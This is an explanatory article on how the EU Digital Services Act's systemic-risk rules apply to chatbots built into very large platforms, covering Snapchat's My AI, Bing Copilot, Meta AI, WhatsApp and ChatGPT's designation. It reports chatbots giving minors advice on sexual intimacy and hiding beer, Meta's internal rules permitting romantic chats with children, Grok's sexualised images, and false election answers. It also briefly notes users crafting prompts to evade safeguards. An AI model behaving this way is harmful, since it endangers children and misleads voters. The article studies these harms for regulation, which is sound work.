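# Chatbots built into very large online platforms as systemic risks under the EU Digital Services Act

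## What the Digital Services Act requires when a very large platform adds a chatbot

The *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, is the EU law on the duties of online intermediaries such as hosting companies, social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Most of its rules deal with content that users post, for instance how a platform must handle a complaint about an illegal photo. The largest services must also assess, at least once a year and before certain launches, what harm their own design and use could do to people in the EU, and then reduce it. The legal term for such harm is systemic risk.

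The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Several of the largest platforms have since added AI assistants, including My AI on Snapchat, Meta AI on WhatsApp and Instagram, and Grok on X. These assistants can produce illegal or harmful content, which the platforms can spread to millions of people. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's systemic-risk rules. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into X over Grok, according to its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution of 26 November 2025*. The law fits this case and the earlier ones awkwardly because it is about other people's content, whereas the platform runs the chatbot itself.

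### How a service becomes very large

In the adopted text, published by the Council of the European Union (2022), the threshold for designation as a very large online platform (VLOP) or very large online search engine (VLOSE) is an average of 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Someone who only sees a post counts as an active user, even without an account. The Commission designates services based on the figures that companies report, or on other information if they report none. The stricter duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. If the service then stays below the threshold for a full year, the Commission must end the designation.

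Designation applies to a service, not to the company behind it. A standalone chatbot, which people open in its own app or on its own site, would have to qualify as a platform or search engine and reach 45 million users by itself, which is the issue with ChatGPT. A chatbot built into a designated service does not have to meet that threshold, however many people use it, but it does have to belong to the service. The European Commission's stated position is that a chatbot "could be in scope of the DSA" when it is part of such a service, which leaves open whether it always is.

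### Three routes to an audience

Suppose a user of a social network asks the assistant about a local politician, and the assistant invents a criminal conviction. If the user tagged the assistant under a post, the answer appears as a reply that anyone who opens the thread can read, whereas only the user sees an answer given in a chat window. The DSA excludes email and private messaging from its definition of an online platform because the sender chooses the limited set of people who receive the message.

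The recommender system, the software that chooses and ranks what each user sees, can also show the public reply to people who never opened the thread and follow nobody in it. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) treat this combination as a separate type of risk, "model-platform integration". They argue that when a platform amplifies a harmful output, the resulting danger can be greater than the sum of its parts, and they cite Grok's sexualised images on X as a nearly perfect example.

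An answer can also move from one route to another. If a user posts a screenshot of a private answer, it becomes ordinary user content, and the platform's usual duties on complaints and removal apply with little doubt. The legally difficult cases are those in which no human has posted the answer, either because the assistant published it or because it stayed in the chat.

### Article 34: assessing the risk

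Article 34 obliges the provider of a designated service to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks in the EU, and lists four groups of them. The chatbot examples here are hypothetical.

- (a) The dissemination of illegal content through the service. A user asks the assistant to undress a woman in a photo, and the assistant publishes the result under her own post.
- (b) Negative effects on fundamental rights, among them dignity, private life, data protection, free expression, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and consumer protection. The politician's invented conviction belongs here.
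- (c) Negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security. The assistant gives voters the wrong registration deadline.
- (d) Negative effects in relation to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious consequences for physical and mental well-being. The assistant coaches a fourteen-year-old through a crash diet.

One output can fall into several groups; the undressed photo plausibly falls into (a), (b) and (d). Only group (a) requires illegal content, and only group (a) mentions dissemination. A pattern of harm in private chats can therefore count under (b) to (d) even if nobody publishes the answers. It is harder to say when such a pattern becomes "systemic", because the DSA does not define the term. Critics surveyed by Hacker and colleagues think this leaves its meaning open to political pressure and to negotiation by the platforms.

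Article 34(2) lists factors the provider must consider: recommender systems and "any other relevant algorithmic system", content moderation, the terms of use and their enforcement, the selection of advertisements, and data practices. The provider must also examine deliberate manipulation of the service, rapid and wide spread of illegal content, and regional or linguistic differences. Most of these factors apply easily to a chatbot. For example, users manipulate the service when they craft prompts to get around its safeguards, and there is a linguistic difference if the chatbot refuses a dangerous request in English but fulfils it in Estonian.

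The first risk assessment is due when the stricter duties begin, and another is due at least once a year after that. A yearly cycle suits chatbots badly, since a company can launch one the week after it files its report. The provider must therefore also carry out an ad hoc assessment before it deploys "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. The DSA gives no test for "critical", but a platform that puts an assistant into every user's search bar would struggle to argue that it falls below the threshold. It is less clear which later changes require a new assessment. An image-editing mode looks like a new functionality, but an edit to the assistant's hidden instructions hardly does, though it may alter the output just as much.

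The provider does not need the Commission's consent to launch a chatbot, and it makes the first judgement about whether the launch is critical enough to require a risk assessment. It must keep the supporting documents, including data from tests of its algorithms, for at least three years and hand them over on request. It must also pay for an independent audit every year. A regulator can easily check whether a dated assessment exists from before the launch, but there is much more room for dispute about whether the launch needed one and whether the work was diligent.

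### Counting exposures: an invented example

The assessment must reflect the severity and probability of each risk. A simple calculation, with invented figures, shows why the route matters so much. An assistant gives 1 million answers a day, and 0.1% of them are harmful, which makes 1,000 harmful answers. Exposures are then the number of answers, times the harmful share, times the readers per answer:

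- Public replies with 500 readers each: 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 500 = 500,000 exposures a day.
- Private answers with one reader each: 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 1 = 1,000 exposures a day.

The model is equally faulty in both cases. If the recommender system then shows one of the public replies to another million people, total exposures rise to 1.5 million, and that reply accounts for two thirds of them. Under the formula, halving either the error rate or the average audience reduces exposures by the same amount, so a platform can work on the model, on distribution, or on both.

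But the count gives every exposure equal weight, although some do much more harm than others. Half a million people may scroll past a crude insult and forget it, while one user in a mental health crisis may spend night after night with an assistant that encourages self-harm. That user adds almost nothing to the total. Neither does the woman in the undressed photo, who is harmed whether or not she sees it. The count also doesn't show how many people were exposed, since one heavy user may account for dozens of exposures. Other readers can contradict or report a false public reply, but nobody else sees a private one, so the 0.1% itself is hard for an outsider to estimate.

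Recital 79 of the DSA, part of the explanatory preamble, suggests that providers consider how many people a harm can affect, whether it is irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. The law does not specify how to weigh the number of people affected against how hard the harm is to reverse.

### Article 35: reducing it

Once the provider has found a risk, Article 35 requires it to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigation measures, with particular attention to their effects on fundamental rights. The article lists eleven kinds of measure, which the provider may use "where applicable". For a chatbot, the obvious ones are changing the feature itself (such as blocking edits to photos of real people), testing and adjusting the algorithm, strengthening internal supervision, and adding age checks or parental controls. The provider could also slow or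 narrow distribution, because the list covers recommender systems.

Point (k) covers deepfakes, meaning generated or manipulated images, audio or video that closely resemble real people, places or events and falsely appear authentic. The measure is to make such items recognisable through prominent markings on the platform's interface, and to give users an easy way to flag them. This is one of the few places where the drafters of the DSA plainly had synthetic media in mind, but it does not mention text, so the invented conviction falls outside it. A label also does little for the woman in the photo, whose complaint is that the image exists and circulates at all. For manipulated intimate images, recital 87 emphasises handling complaints quickly and removing the material without undue delay.

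### Whose content is it?

The main legal difficulty comes from the DSA's basic category, the intermediary service, which transmits or stores information "provided by a recipient of the service", meaning a user. An online platform also spreads that information to the public at the user's request. With a chatbot, the user supplies a prompt, but the service composes the answer. Article 2(2) excludes from the DSA any service that is not an intermediary service, even if a company offers it through one.

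A host is not liable for users' illegal content if it does not know about the content or removes it promptly after finding out. This protection does not cover information that the provider itself supplies (Recital 18), so a platform would struggle to claim it for its own assistant's output. Whether the platform must also assess the assistant's risks is a separate question, which depends on the wording of Article 34.

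The Act's wording favours covering built-in chatbots. Providers must assess the risks that arise from how "their service and its related systems" are designed or work. Algorithmic systems count among these, and the duty does not depend on who wrote the content. The definition of illegal content in the Council of the European Union's text likewise covers any information that breaks the law, whatever its origin. Group (a) refers to "dissemination" rather than the defined term "dissemination to the public", which presupposes that the user who provided the information requested it. An assistant that reads posts, replies under them and supplies material for the recommender system seems, on an ordinary reading, to be at least a related system.

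A company could argue that "their service" can only mean the intermediary service, since the DSA governs nothing else. Recital 15 supports this reading by providing that where a provider offers several services, the rules apply only to those within their scope. On this view, the chatbot is a separate product that merely shares an app with a social network, and "related systems" are those that handle user content, such as ranking, moderation and advertising. The definition of content moderation also supports this reading. It covers only information that users provide, so a filter on the assistant's own answers is not content moderation in the DSA's sense. Hacker and colleagues describe the question of which systems Article 34 covers as a central problem of interpretation, even apart from chatbots.

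The objection seems weakest for public replies. The platform stores, displays and ranks them like any other post, and the danger comes from how the platform functions, regardless of who wrote the text. The objection is stronger for a private assistant in a separate tab, which would work just as well without the social network.

### Recital 118 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's later general law on artificial intelligence, also supports the view that the DSA covers built-in chatbots. According to recital 118 in the text from the Council of the European Union (2024), AI systems or models "are subject to the risk-management framework" of the DSA to the extent that they are embedded in a designated platform or search engine. A recital explains a law but creates no duties, and one in the AI Act cannot change Article 34 of the DSA. Still, recital 118 is hard to reconcile with the idea that lawmakers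 thought built-in chatbots fell outside the DSA.

Under the same recital, if the DSA framework applies, the corresponding AI Act obligations are presumed fulfilled unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover emerge in the models. Hacker and colleagues doubt that this presumption can hold in practice and argue for a joint assessment under both laws. One team may test the model for safety while another reviews content moderation, and perhaps neither checks how the model and the moderation work in combination.

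In July 2026, lawmakers kept the DSA ahead of the AI Act for AI in very large services. Recital 32 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, makes the DSA's rules on assessment, mitigation and audit the "first point of entry" for these systems. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for the AI Act, is their only supervisor under that Act and can still pursue breaches afterwards. Officials may use information obtained under one law for the purposes of the other only if the company agrees, which could slow a joint inquiry considerably.

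The same amendment bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers tools with other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Commission had concluded that the AI Act's earlier prohibitions on manipulation and exploitation did not cover these systems. An undressing feature inside a platform can therefore breach the AI Act even if the platform's DSA documentation is in order.

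### From a question to a fine

The Commission usually starts enforcing the DSA with a request for information, which formally asks a company for answers and documents but does not imply a breach. It can send a simple request or adopt a binding decision. In either case, it can fine the company up to 1% of its annual income or worldwide turnover for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. It can impose the same fine for failing to reply only if it requested the information by decision. Before opening a case, the Commission can also order a company to preserve documents, require it to explain its algorithms and inspect its premises.

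If the Commission suspects an infringement, it may open formal proceedings. The company can then offer commitments, and the Commission may make them binding and close the case. If there is an apparent breach and users face an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can impose interim measures. If the case stays open, the Commission continues to gather evidence and, if the suspicion holds, sends the company preliminary findings. The company then gets access to the file and at least 14 days to reply.

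If the Commission issues a final decision of non-compliance, it can fine the company up to 6% of its total worldwide annual turnover, provided the company acted intentionally or negligently. For a breach of the systemic-risk rules, the company must also draw up an action plan and have an independent auditor check it. If the company still does not comply, the Commission can charge it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day. If serious harm persists and every other power has failed, the Commission can ask the national regulator to seek a court order that temporarily restricts access to the service.

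To establish a breach of Articles 34 and 35, the Commission has to show that the assessment was missing, late or careless, or that the mitigation was inadequate. A single appalling answer from a chatbot may be good evidence of both failures, but it is not enough to prove either. The DSA sets no deadline for finishing an investigation. The Commission's power to fine expires five years after the infringement ends, but each request for information restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, and court proceedings can extend that limit.

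## 2023–2024: Snapchat's My AI, Bing and the Commission's first questions about generative AI

Snap, the American company behind the messaging app Snapchat, began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023 and released one, My AI, on 27 February. Only subscribers to the paid version, Snapchat+, could use it until 19 April, when Snap made it available to all users. The most detailed public account of the launch comes from an investigation by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

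### How My AI works and who used it

My AI looks like another chat contact and accepts text, pictures and voice notes. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), Snap passes each question to OpenAI, whose language model writes the answer. Snap also sends some of the user's earlier questions, whether the user's stated age is between 13 and 17, the user's city if the user shares location, and instructions on how the chatbot should reply. It then checks the answer for listed terms and shows an error message if it finds any. For questions on certain topics, Snap shows vetted information and self-help resources instead. If a question suggests that the user wants to buy something, Snap forwards it to Microsoft, which generates an advertisement to go inside the reply.

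Because no step in this process publishes the answer, My AI is close to a purely private assistant, the type of chatbot for which a company has its strongest argument that the DSA does not apply.

Teenagers were heavy early users of My AI. While only subscribers had the chatbot, 13- to 17-year-olds made up about 35.5% of its average daily users in the UK, but only about 25.5% of daily Snapchat+ subscribers. In April 2023, the month of the general release, they were about 13% of monthly users. The daily and monthly shares are hard to compare, because a monthly count includes everyone who tried the chatbot once, and teenagers may have come back more often than adults. The ICO blacked out the absolute numbers in its decision, but its earlier announcement, *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023), gives the UK total as several million.

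Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested My AI with accounts posing as minors. The chatbot advised them on sexual intimacy and on where to hide beer. In a second review, titled *My AI*, the testers could still "easily recreate similar results" and also found answers that reinforced ageist and sexist stereotypes. They objected that the chatbot was always on for teenagers unless a parent restricted it through Family Center, Snapchat's parental controls.

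### The British investigation

The ICO's case concerned a different failing, in Snap's data protection impact assessment. UK law requires a company to carry out this assessment before it starts any high-risk use of personal data. The duty resembles the DSA's ad hoc risk assessment, but it covers only risks from the use of personal data.

Snap dated its first assessment 24 February 2023, three days before the launch, and revised it three times by 26 May. In all four versions, Snap recorded that the risk to users aged 13 to 17 remained high even after its safeguards, and marked it as "accepted". A company that reaches this conclusion must consult the regulator before it goes ahead, but Snap did not. It had asked for a meeting in March and put My AI on the draft agenda, but the meeting took place on 20 April, the day after the general release. When the ICO then asked for the assessment, Snap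 called it a "live document" and declined to share it. The ICO did not have all four versions without redactions until 5 June, after a formal demand.

In October 2023 the ICO provisionally concluded that Snap had broken the law. In its view, Snap had not properly described what it did with users' data, or considered how generative AI changed the kind of data it received. It also had not assessed the risks of marketing to teenagers and of handling sensitive data on a large scale. Snap had removed an in-app warning against sharing confidential information with My AI, and the assessments did not explain why. The ICO proposed to make Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until a new assessment met the legal standard.

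The ICO never issued that order. On 22 November Snap submitted a fifth, much more detailed assessment, which satisfied the regulator. Snap said the "high" rating for the risk to teenagers was a recording error. A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that the company had settled on "medium" before the launch and that nobody had noticed the mistake as it passed from one version to the next. The ICO remarked that Snap had repeated an important error four times despite describing its process as "careful, thorough and rigorous", but it accepted the explanation and closed the case in May 2024.

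The ICO approved only Snap's assessment as it stood on 22 November 2023, almost nine months after the launch, and made no findings about the wider use of data in My AI. The investigation led to a better assessment, but it did not address the advice that Common Sense Media's testers had received.

### My AI under the Digital Services Act

According to the ICO's *Other decisions* (2024), all Snapchat users had My AI from 19 April 2023. The Commission designated Snapchat as a VLOP on 25 April, and the stricter duties began four months later. Snap therefore had no duty under the DSA to assess My AI before releasing it. If the Act covers My AI at all, Snap should have included the chatbot's risks in its first regular assessment and in each yearly one since.

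Snap publishes these assessments. On its *European Union* page, it says they cover the risks of "Snapchat's online platforms". For its transparency reports, Snap lists those platforms as Spotlight (a public video feed), For You, Public Profiles, Maps, Lenses and Advertising. My AI is not on the list. Snap took a similar position at a meeting on child safety in March 2026. Asked which content on Snapchat the DSA covers, it said only the "public part of the platform", according to notes published by Better Internet for Kids (2026).

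Under this narrow reading of the law, a private chatbot is a separate product. But the list does not settle what Snap must assess, because Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems".

Snap's general approach to risk assessment also suits a chatbot poorly. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the seven pages on physical and mental well-being in one of Snap's assessments deal largely with risks from content. The institute also criticises the platforms' reports more broadly for concentrating on what users post and neglecting how the product's own design can cause harm. Nearly all of My AI's risk comes from its design, since no other user writes its answers.

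The Commission has since opened formal proceedings against Snapchat, on 26 March 2026, but not over the chatbot. The press release, republished as EU Reporter's *Commission investigates Snapchat's compliance with child protection rules*, names five areas:

- checks on users' ages
- grooming and the recruitment of minors for crime
- default account settings
- information about the sale of drugs, vapes and other prohibited products
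- the tools for reporting illegal content

The Commission analysed Snap's risk assessments for 2023, 2024 and 2025 before it opened the case. It may have found nothing to pursue on My AI, or it may have prioritised more urgent dangers to children. Nothing in the announcement favours either explanation.

### The questions of 14 March 2024

On 14 March 2024 the Commission sent requests for information about generative AI to the search engines Bing and Google Search and to the platforms Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X. The EU's AI Act was not yet in force, and the AP's *Europe asks Google, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms* described the DSA as one of the existing laws the EU was using to govern AI in the meantime.

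As Irish Legal News' *EU asks online platforms how they're minimising AI risks* summarised them, the requests named three dangers. One was "hallucinations", the false information that a chatbot presents as fact. The others were the viral spread of deepfakes and the automated manipulation of services in ways that could mislead voters. The Commission wanted information and internal documents on each company's risk assessments and mitigation measures. These had to cover the effects of generative AI on:

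- elections
- the spread of illegal content
- fundamental rights
- gender-based violence
- the protection of minors
- mental well-being
- personal data
- consumer protection
- intellectual property

Most of this list follows the four groups of systemic risk in Article 34. The companies had until 5 April to answer the questions on elections and until 26 April for the rest.

The Commission's questions covered both the creation and the dissemination of AI content. A platform that only hosts deepfakes made elsewhere has a familiar, if difficult, moderation problem, whereas questions about creation concern the company's own tools. In asking them, the Commission made the working assumption that Articles 34 and 35 can apply to the output of those tools, even though no user wrote it. Companies could reply without accepting this assumption, and no court had ruled on it.

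A single deepfake can also involve two of the eight services. Someone might make a fake picture of a candidate with Bing's image generator and post it on X, where the recommender system spreads it. Microsoft could then point out that Bing didn't distribute the picture, and X could point out that it didn't make it. Asking both kinds of company the same questions was therefore sensible, at least for gathering evidence.

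### The election guidelines

Twelve days after sending the requests, the Commission approved guidelines on how very large services should reduce risks to elections, including those from generative AI. It formally adopted them on 26 April 2024, about six weeks before the European Parliament elections in June. The Decoder's *EU outlines possible safety guidelines for generative AI in elections* highlights the recommendations that providers make AI-generated content identifiable, for example with watermarks, and base it on reliable sources. The guidelines also encourage media literacy and cooperation with national authorities.

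The two recommendations address different problems. A watermark helps someone who comes across a synthetic picture in a feed, but not a voter who knowingly asks a chatbot when the polls close and gets the wrong time. The second recommendation, tying answers to a reliable source such as the electoral authority, can help that voter, although the chatbot can still misread the source.

The guidelines rest on Article 35(3) of the DSA, which lets the Commission recommend mitigation measures for particular risks. They do not bind companies as the Act does, but a service that chooses another approach must prove to the Commission that its own measures work equally well, according to Irish Legal News' *EU publishes election guidance for big tech companies*. In practice, this gives the Commission a standard for judging chatbots that the general wording of Article 35 does not provide.

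### Bing and the binding request

Microsoft had built two generative tools into Bing, the chatbot Copilot and the image generator Image Creator by Designer. According to The Decoder, AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, had already investigated the chatbot's answers and found misinformation, including about elections. Such tests can show that a chatbot misinforms voters, but they can't show whether Microsoft had foreseen the problem or what it had tried to do about it, because that evidence was in the company's internal files.

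Microsoft answered the March request but left out some of the documents and data the Commission wanted. On 17 May the Commission issued a binding decision requiring Microsoft to provide them by 27 May. The press release, the European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024), says that the Commission suspected Bing of breaching the DSA over hallucinations, deepfakes and automated manipulation, with possible harm to civic discourse and elections. Microsoft risked a fine and daily penalties if it did not reply.

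The mention of hallucinations is legally the most interesting part. A false answer from Copilot normally reaches one person, as does an answer from My AI. The Commission still considered false answers a possible systemic risk, which suggests that it does not think an answer has to be public to pose one. This argument applies only partly to Snapchat, because Snap can more plausibly call My AI a separate product. Microsoft could hardly say the same of Copilot in Bing, since answering questions is what a search engine is for.

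The European Commission's list of enforcement actions, updated on 6 November 2026, shows no formal proceedings against Bing and no fine. The next entry for Bing is another request for information, on 23 September 2025. This was probably part of a joint inquiry into something else, since Apple's App Store, Booking.com and Google Search have entries for the same day. Microsoft may have handed over the documents and persuaded the Commission that its safeguards were adequate, or the Commission may have prioritised other cases. The Commission has not said publicly whether its suspicion was justified, two and a half years after announcing it.

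### What became public

The European Commission also sent X a second round of questions on 8 May 2024, asking for more detail on how it had assessed and reduced the risks that generative AI tools would harm elections and fundamental rights or spread illegal content. The request was part of an investigation into X that had been open since December 2023. According to the request, X had already described some of its measures in earlier replies.

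The replies are not public. The Commission's list links only to a press release for each request, though for several later steps, such as the December 2025 decision to fine X, it links to the decision itself. Readers can therefore learn what the Commission asked Microsoft in May 2024 and that Microsoft's first answer was incomplete, but not what Microsoft said or what was missing. The ICO's decision on My AI, even with its redacted figures, contains far more detail about how a company assessed its chatbot than anything the Commission published about these eight services in 2024.

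The companies' yearly risk reports fill part of the gap. Google (2024) completed its report in August 2024, five months after the request, with sections on the risks and opportunities of AI and on disclosing synthetic content. Its next report (Google, 2025) adds a section on the introduction of AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. But companies write these reports themselves and choose how much to say about a given feature. The Commission and the national regulators have also published a first joint overview of systemic risks across the very large services. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*, the overview's key findings cover the impact of generative AI. But Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* notes that the regulators stressed that the overview did not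 set enforcement priorities.

The requests obliged eight large services to account for generative AI under Articles 34 and 35, less than seven months after the first of those services became subject to these duties. The Commission also obtained internal documents that outside testers could not have seen. The requests did not establish that any company had broken the law. X is the only one of the eight services with an entry in the Commission's list that mentions a chatbot by name, and the Commission added that entry in January 2026.

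## 2025–2026: Meta AI in WhatsApp and Instagram, and which parts of a chatbot the law covers

When the Commission questioned Facebook and Instagram about generative AI in March 2024, their owner, Meta, did not yet offer its chatbot in the EU. Meta AI had been available in the United States since September 2023 and reached India and the UK during 2024. Meta postponed the European launch after the Irish data protection regulator objected to its plan to train language models on the data of adult Facebook and Instagram users. The EU rollout began in March 2025.

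### The missing risk assessment

Stieffatre reports in *Meta rolls out new artificial intelligence functionalities in EU* that the Commission had received no information from Meta about the new functions when they launched. The following week, the Commission was still waiting for a risk assessment. Kroet reports in *Meta's AI tool still not cleared for use by EU Commission* that a spokesperson said "certain aspects" of Meta AI fell within the scope of the DSA, but the article does not identify them. Meta replied that it had been "fully transparent" with the Commission and was confident that it complied with the law.

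On 2 June 2025, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital policy commissioner, told a member of the European Parliament that Meta would submit the assessment "shortly", according to MLex's *Meta to submit AI chatbot risk assessment 'shortly,' EU's Virkunnen says* (2025). Meta AI had by then been available in Europe for more than two months. Bertuzzi and Brandstätter (2025), in *Meta yet to file AI chatbot risk assessment report*, confirmed the same day that Meta had not filed it. Neither Meta nor the Commission appears to have announced a filing since.

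The delay suggests, but doesn't prove, that Meta breached the duty to assess critical new features before launch. Sending the report to the regulators is a separate duty, so Meta could have finished the assessment on time and sent it late. It could also have concluded that a chat function would not have a "critical" impact on its risks, though that fits poorly with its promise to submit the report after all.

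Google handled the same duty differently, submitting an ad hoc assessment of its AI Overviews before their EU launch, as Ferrari (2025) reported. The Commission can also punish a poor assessment. In May 2026 it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks of illegal products, according to PPC Land (2026). The Commission has announced no proceedings against Meta over the chatbot.

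### What Meta has published

In May 2026, Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* included yearly risk reports for Facebook and Instagram, the obvious place to look for an account of Meta AI, but had no separate category for ad hoc assessments. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which national regulators work with the Commission, says companies must publish ad hoc assessments too. An assessment of Meta AI filed in the summer of 2025 should therefore be public by now, at least in redacted form.

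The Board's report quotes several passages from Instagram's 2025 risk report. In one, Meta lists "GenAI advancements" among the trends that could affect public security. In another, it names "AI kissing apps" and nudification tools as emerging threats. In both, Meta describes AI as coming to Instagram from outside, and none of the quoted passages mentions Meta's own assistant. The Board chose the passages as illustrations, so Meta may discuss the assistant elsewhere in its reports.

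The main social platforms' 2025 DSA reports were the first after Meta AI's European launch. Bernard (2025), in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*, compared them with the previous year's and found "surprisingly little new material" on generative AI, except from Google. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* compared the protections that Meta and TikTok describe to EU regulators with internal documents from American lawsuits, and found significant gaps between the descriptions and how well the protections worked.

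Getting the documents from the Commission is not easy either. It refused one applicant access to a large social media company's risk assessment, which the European Ombudsman found to be maladministration (*Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*, 2025).

### Chatbots and minors

In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. Under these rules, a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

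Later that month Meta said it would train its chatbots not to talk with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance. In October it announced controls that would let parents switch off private chats with its AI characters, chatbots with invented personalities. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready, but kept the general assistant available to them.

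This evidence differs from the tests of Snapchat's My AI. When a tester gets bad advice from a chatbot, a safeguard has failed, perhaps by accident. Meta's staff had considered such conversations in advance and written that they were acceptable, which would matter a great deal to a regulator judging whether the company had assessed its risks diligently. But the document does not show how often these conversations happened, or whether any child in the EU had one. The Commission would need evidence of both to argue that the risk was systemic in the EU.

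In April 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of under-13s using Instagram and Facebook. It cited evidence that roughly 10–12% of children under 13 do so, according to The Paypers' *EU finds Meta in breach of DSA over minor access failures*. The case is about access to the platforms, but it also matters for the chatbot because a ten-year-old who has registered as an adult gets none of the protections that Meta reserves for teenagers.

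In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on protecting minors on online platforms, which also address built-in AI. The Commission told Parliament that, under the guidelines, platforms should warn minors that talking to an AI feature differs from talking to a human and that its information may be wrong. Such a warning could help a child who takes the chatbot for a person or an authority, but it would do little for a lonely fifteen-year-old who already knows that the affectionate character is software.

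The Board also discussed the subject in its report of 1 July 2026, which covers the year to mid-February 2026. The Board wrote that "concerns have also arisen" about the effect of chatbots on minors' mental well-being and about the spread of child sexual abuse material. Some civil society organisations told the Board that embedded chatbots and agents could contribute to misinformation, cyberbullying and grooming. Save the Children Denmark pointed out that platforms now build AI tools in by default, so children come across them without looking for them.

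These passages show that regulators are concerned about chatbots, but they are weak evidence of harm. The Board says that it describes risks, not harm that has occurred, and that it does not evaluate any company's compliance or yet endorse any protective measure as good practice. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the Board's first report, argues that the Board needs to examine the companies' assessments critically, which the second report does not do for chatbots.

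### WhatsApp becomes a very large platform

Until 2026, Facebook and Instagram were the only apps carrying Meta AI that were subject to the stricter duties. The Commission added WhatsApp on 26 January 2026 because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting updates to a wide audience. Channels had an average of 51.7 million monthly users in the EU in the first half of 2025, according to Foo and Rasmussen (2026). Meta had until mid-May to comply.

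The European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) describes WhatsApp as a "hybrid service", partly a platform and partly a private messenger. Messages, photos and calls between users remain outside the definition of an online platform. Lacourt (2026), in *European Commission designates Whatsapp as a VLOP under the DSA*, therefore treats the new duties as applying to Channels. The Commission's notice does not mention Meta AI, which does not clearly fit either part.

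If a user asks Meta AI when voter registration closes and it gives a date a week too late, how far the DSA applies depends on where the answer appears.

When Meta AI gives the wrong date in its own chat, only the user sees it. The exchange looks like private messaging, but the exclusion for private messaging fits it poorly. The Commission describes the excluded service as one for messages to "other users", and Meta AI is not a user. The exclusion protects correspondence between people, whereas here a company's software is answering its own customer. Even if the exclusion does not apply, the chat is not automatically part of the platform. The Commission would have to show that Meta AI is a "related system" of the designated service. That is hard if the service is Channels, because the assistant would work just as well without Channels.

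Instagram should be an easier case, since the Commission designated it as a social network and not for a single broadcasting feature. But Meta files its transparency reports for Instagram Direct, the app's private messaging feature, under services that are not very large platforms. Under that classification, a teenager who chats with Meta AI in their direct messages is outside the designated service, even though they are still in the Instagram app.

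If a member calls Meta AI into a group chat and it gives a wrong date, everyone in the group sees it. In a family or school class group, this is still private messaging, because someone decided who could join. Under Recital 14 of the DSA, information posted in a group can count as disseminated to the public if the group admits anyone who applies, without a human decision. An open group with hundreds of members might therefore qualify, but the Commission based WhatsApp's designation on Channels alone and has not said how it would treat such groups. As with any chatbot, it is also unsettled whether the answer counts as information from a user.

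The clearest of the three cases is someone who runs a Channel and copies the wrong date from Meta AI into an update for 200,000 followers. A user has posted content on the designated part of the service, so Meta must assess and reduce the risk of election misinformation there, whether the text came from Meta AI, another chatbot or the user. It is unsettled whether Meta must also fix the assistant that produced the error or only moderate the Channel. The phrase "related systems" gives the Commission a reasonable argument that Meta must fix the assistant, and the argument would be stronger if Meta let the assistant draft or publish updates inside Channels.

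The private chat, where the law is least certain, is also becoming harder to inspect. On 13 May 2026, days before the WhatsApp deadline, Meta launched Incognito Chat, a mode for temporary text conversations with Meta AI that the company can neither read nor save, according to *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* (Jungco, 2026). This benefits someone asking about an illness or a debt, but it also means that Meta cannot count harmful answers in real conversations and would have to rely on test accounts and user complaints. Virkkunen told lawmakers in July that EU rules do not explicitly rule out such a system and that the Commission was monitoring it, according to *WhatsApp's AI incognito mode under 'monitoring' for possible EU AI Act breach* (MLex, 2026).

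The Law Society of Ireland's *Meta's AI rivals must have WhatsApp access* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta, in a competition case, to restore free access for rivals. WhatsApp users may therefore also have other assistants to choose from.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Commission took a different route for ChatGPT, which is not built into another platform, and designated it as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. This made ChatGPT the first standalone AI service under the Commission's direct supervision under the DSA, according to *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook* (Brandstätter and Tar, 2026). OpenAI had declared an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than Bing's 119 million. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI's figure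 counts only users of ChatGPT's search function, not its whole audience.

The DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users enter queries to search "in principle, all websites". It can return results "in any format", as long as they contain information on what the user asked for. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* quotes the Commission's brief reasoning that ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web" and is "hence" a hybrid service that qualifies as a search engine.

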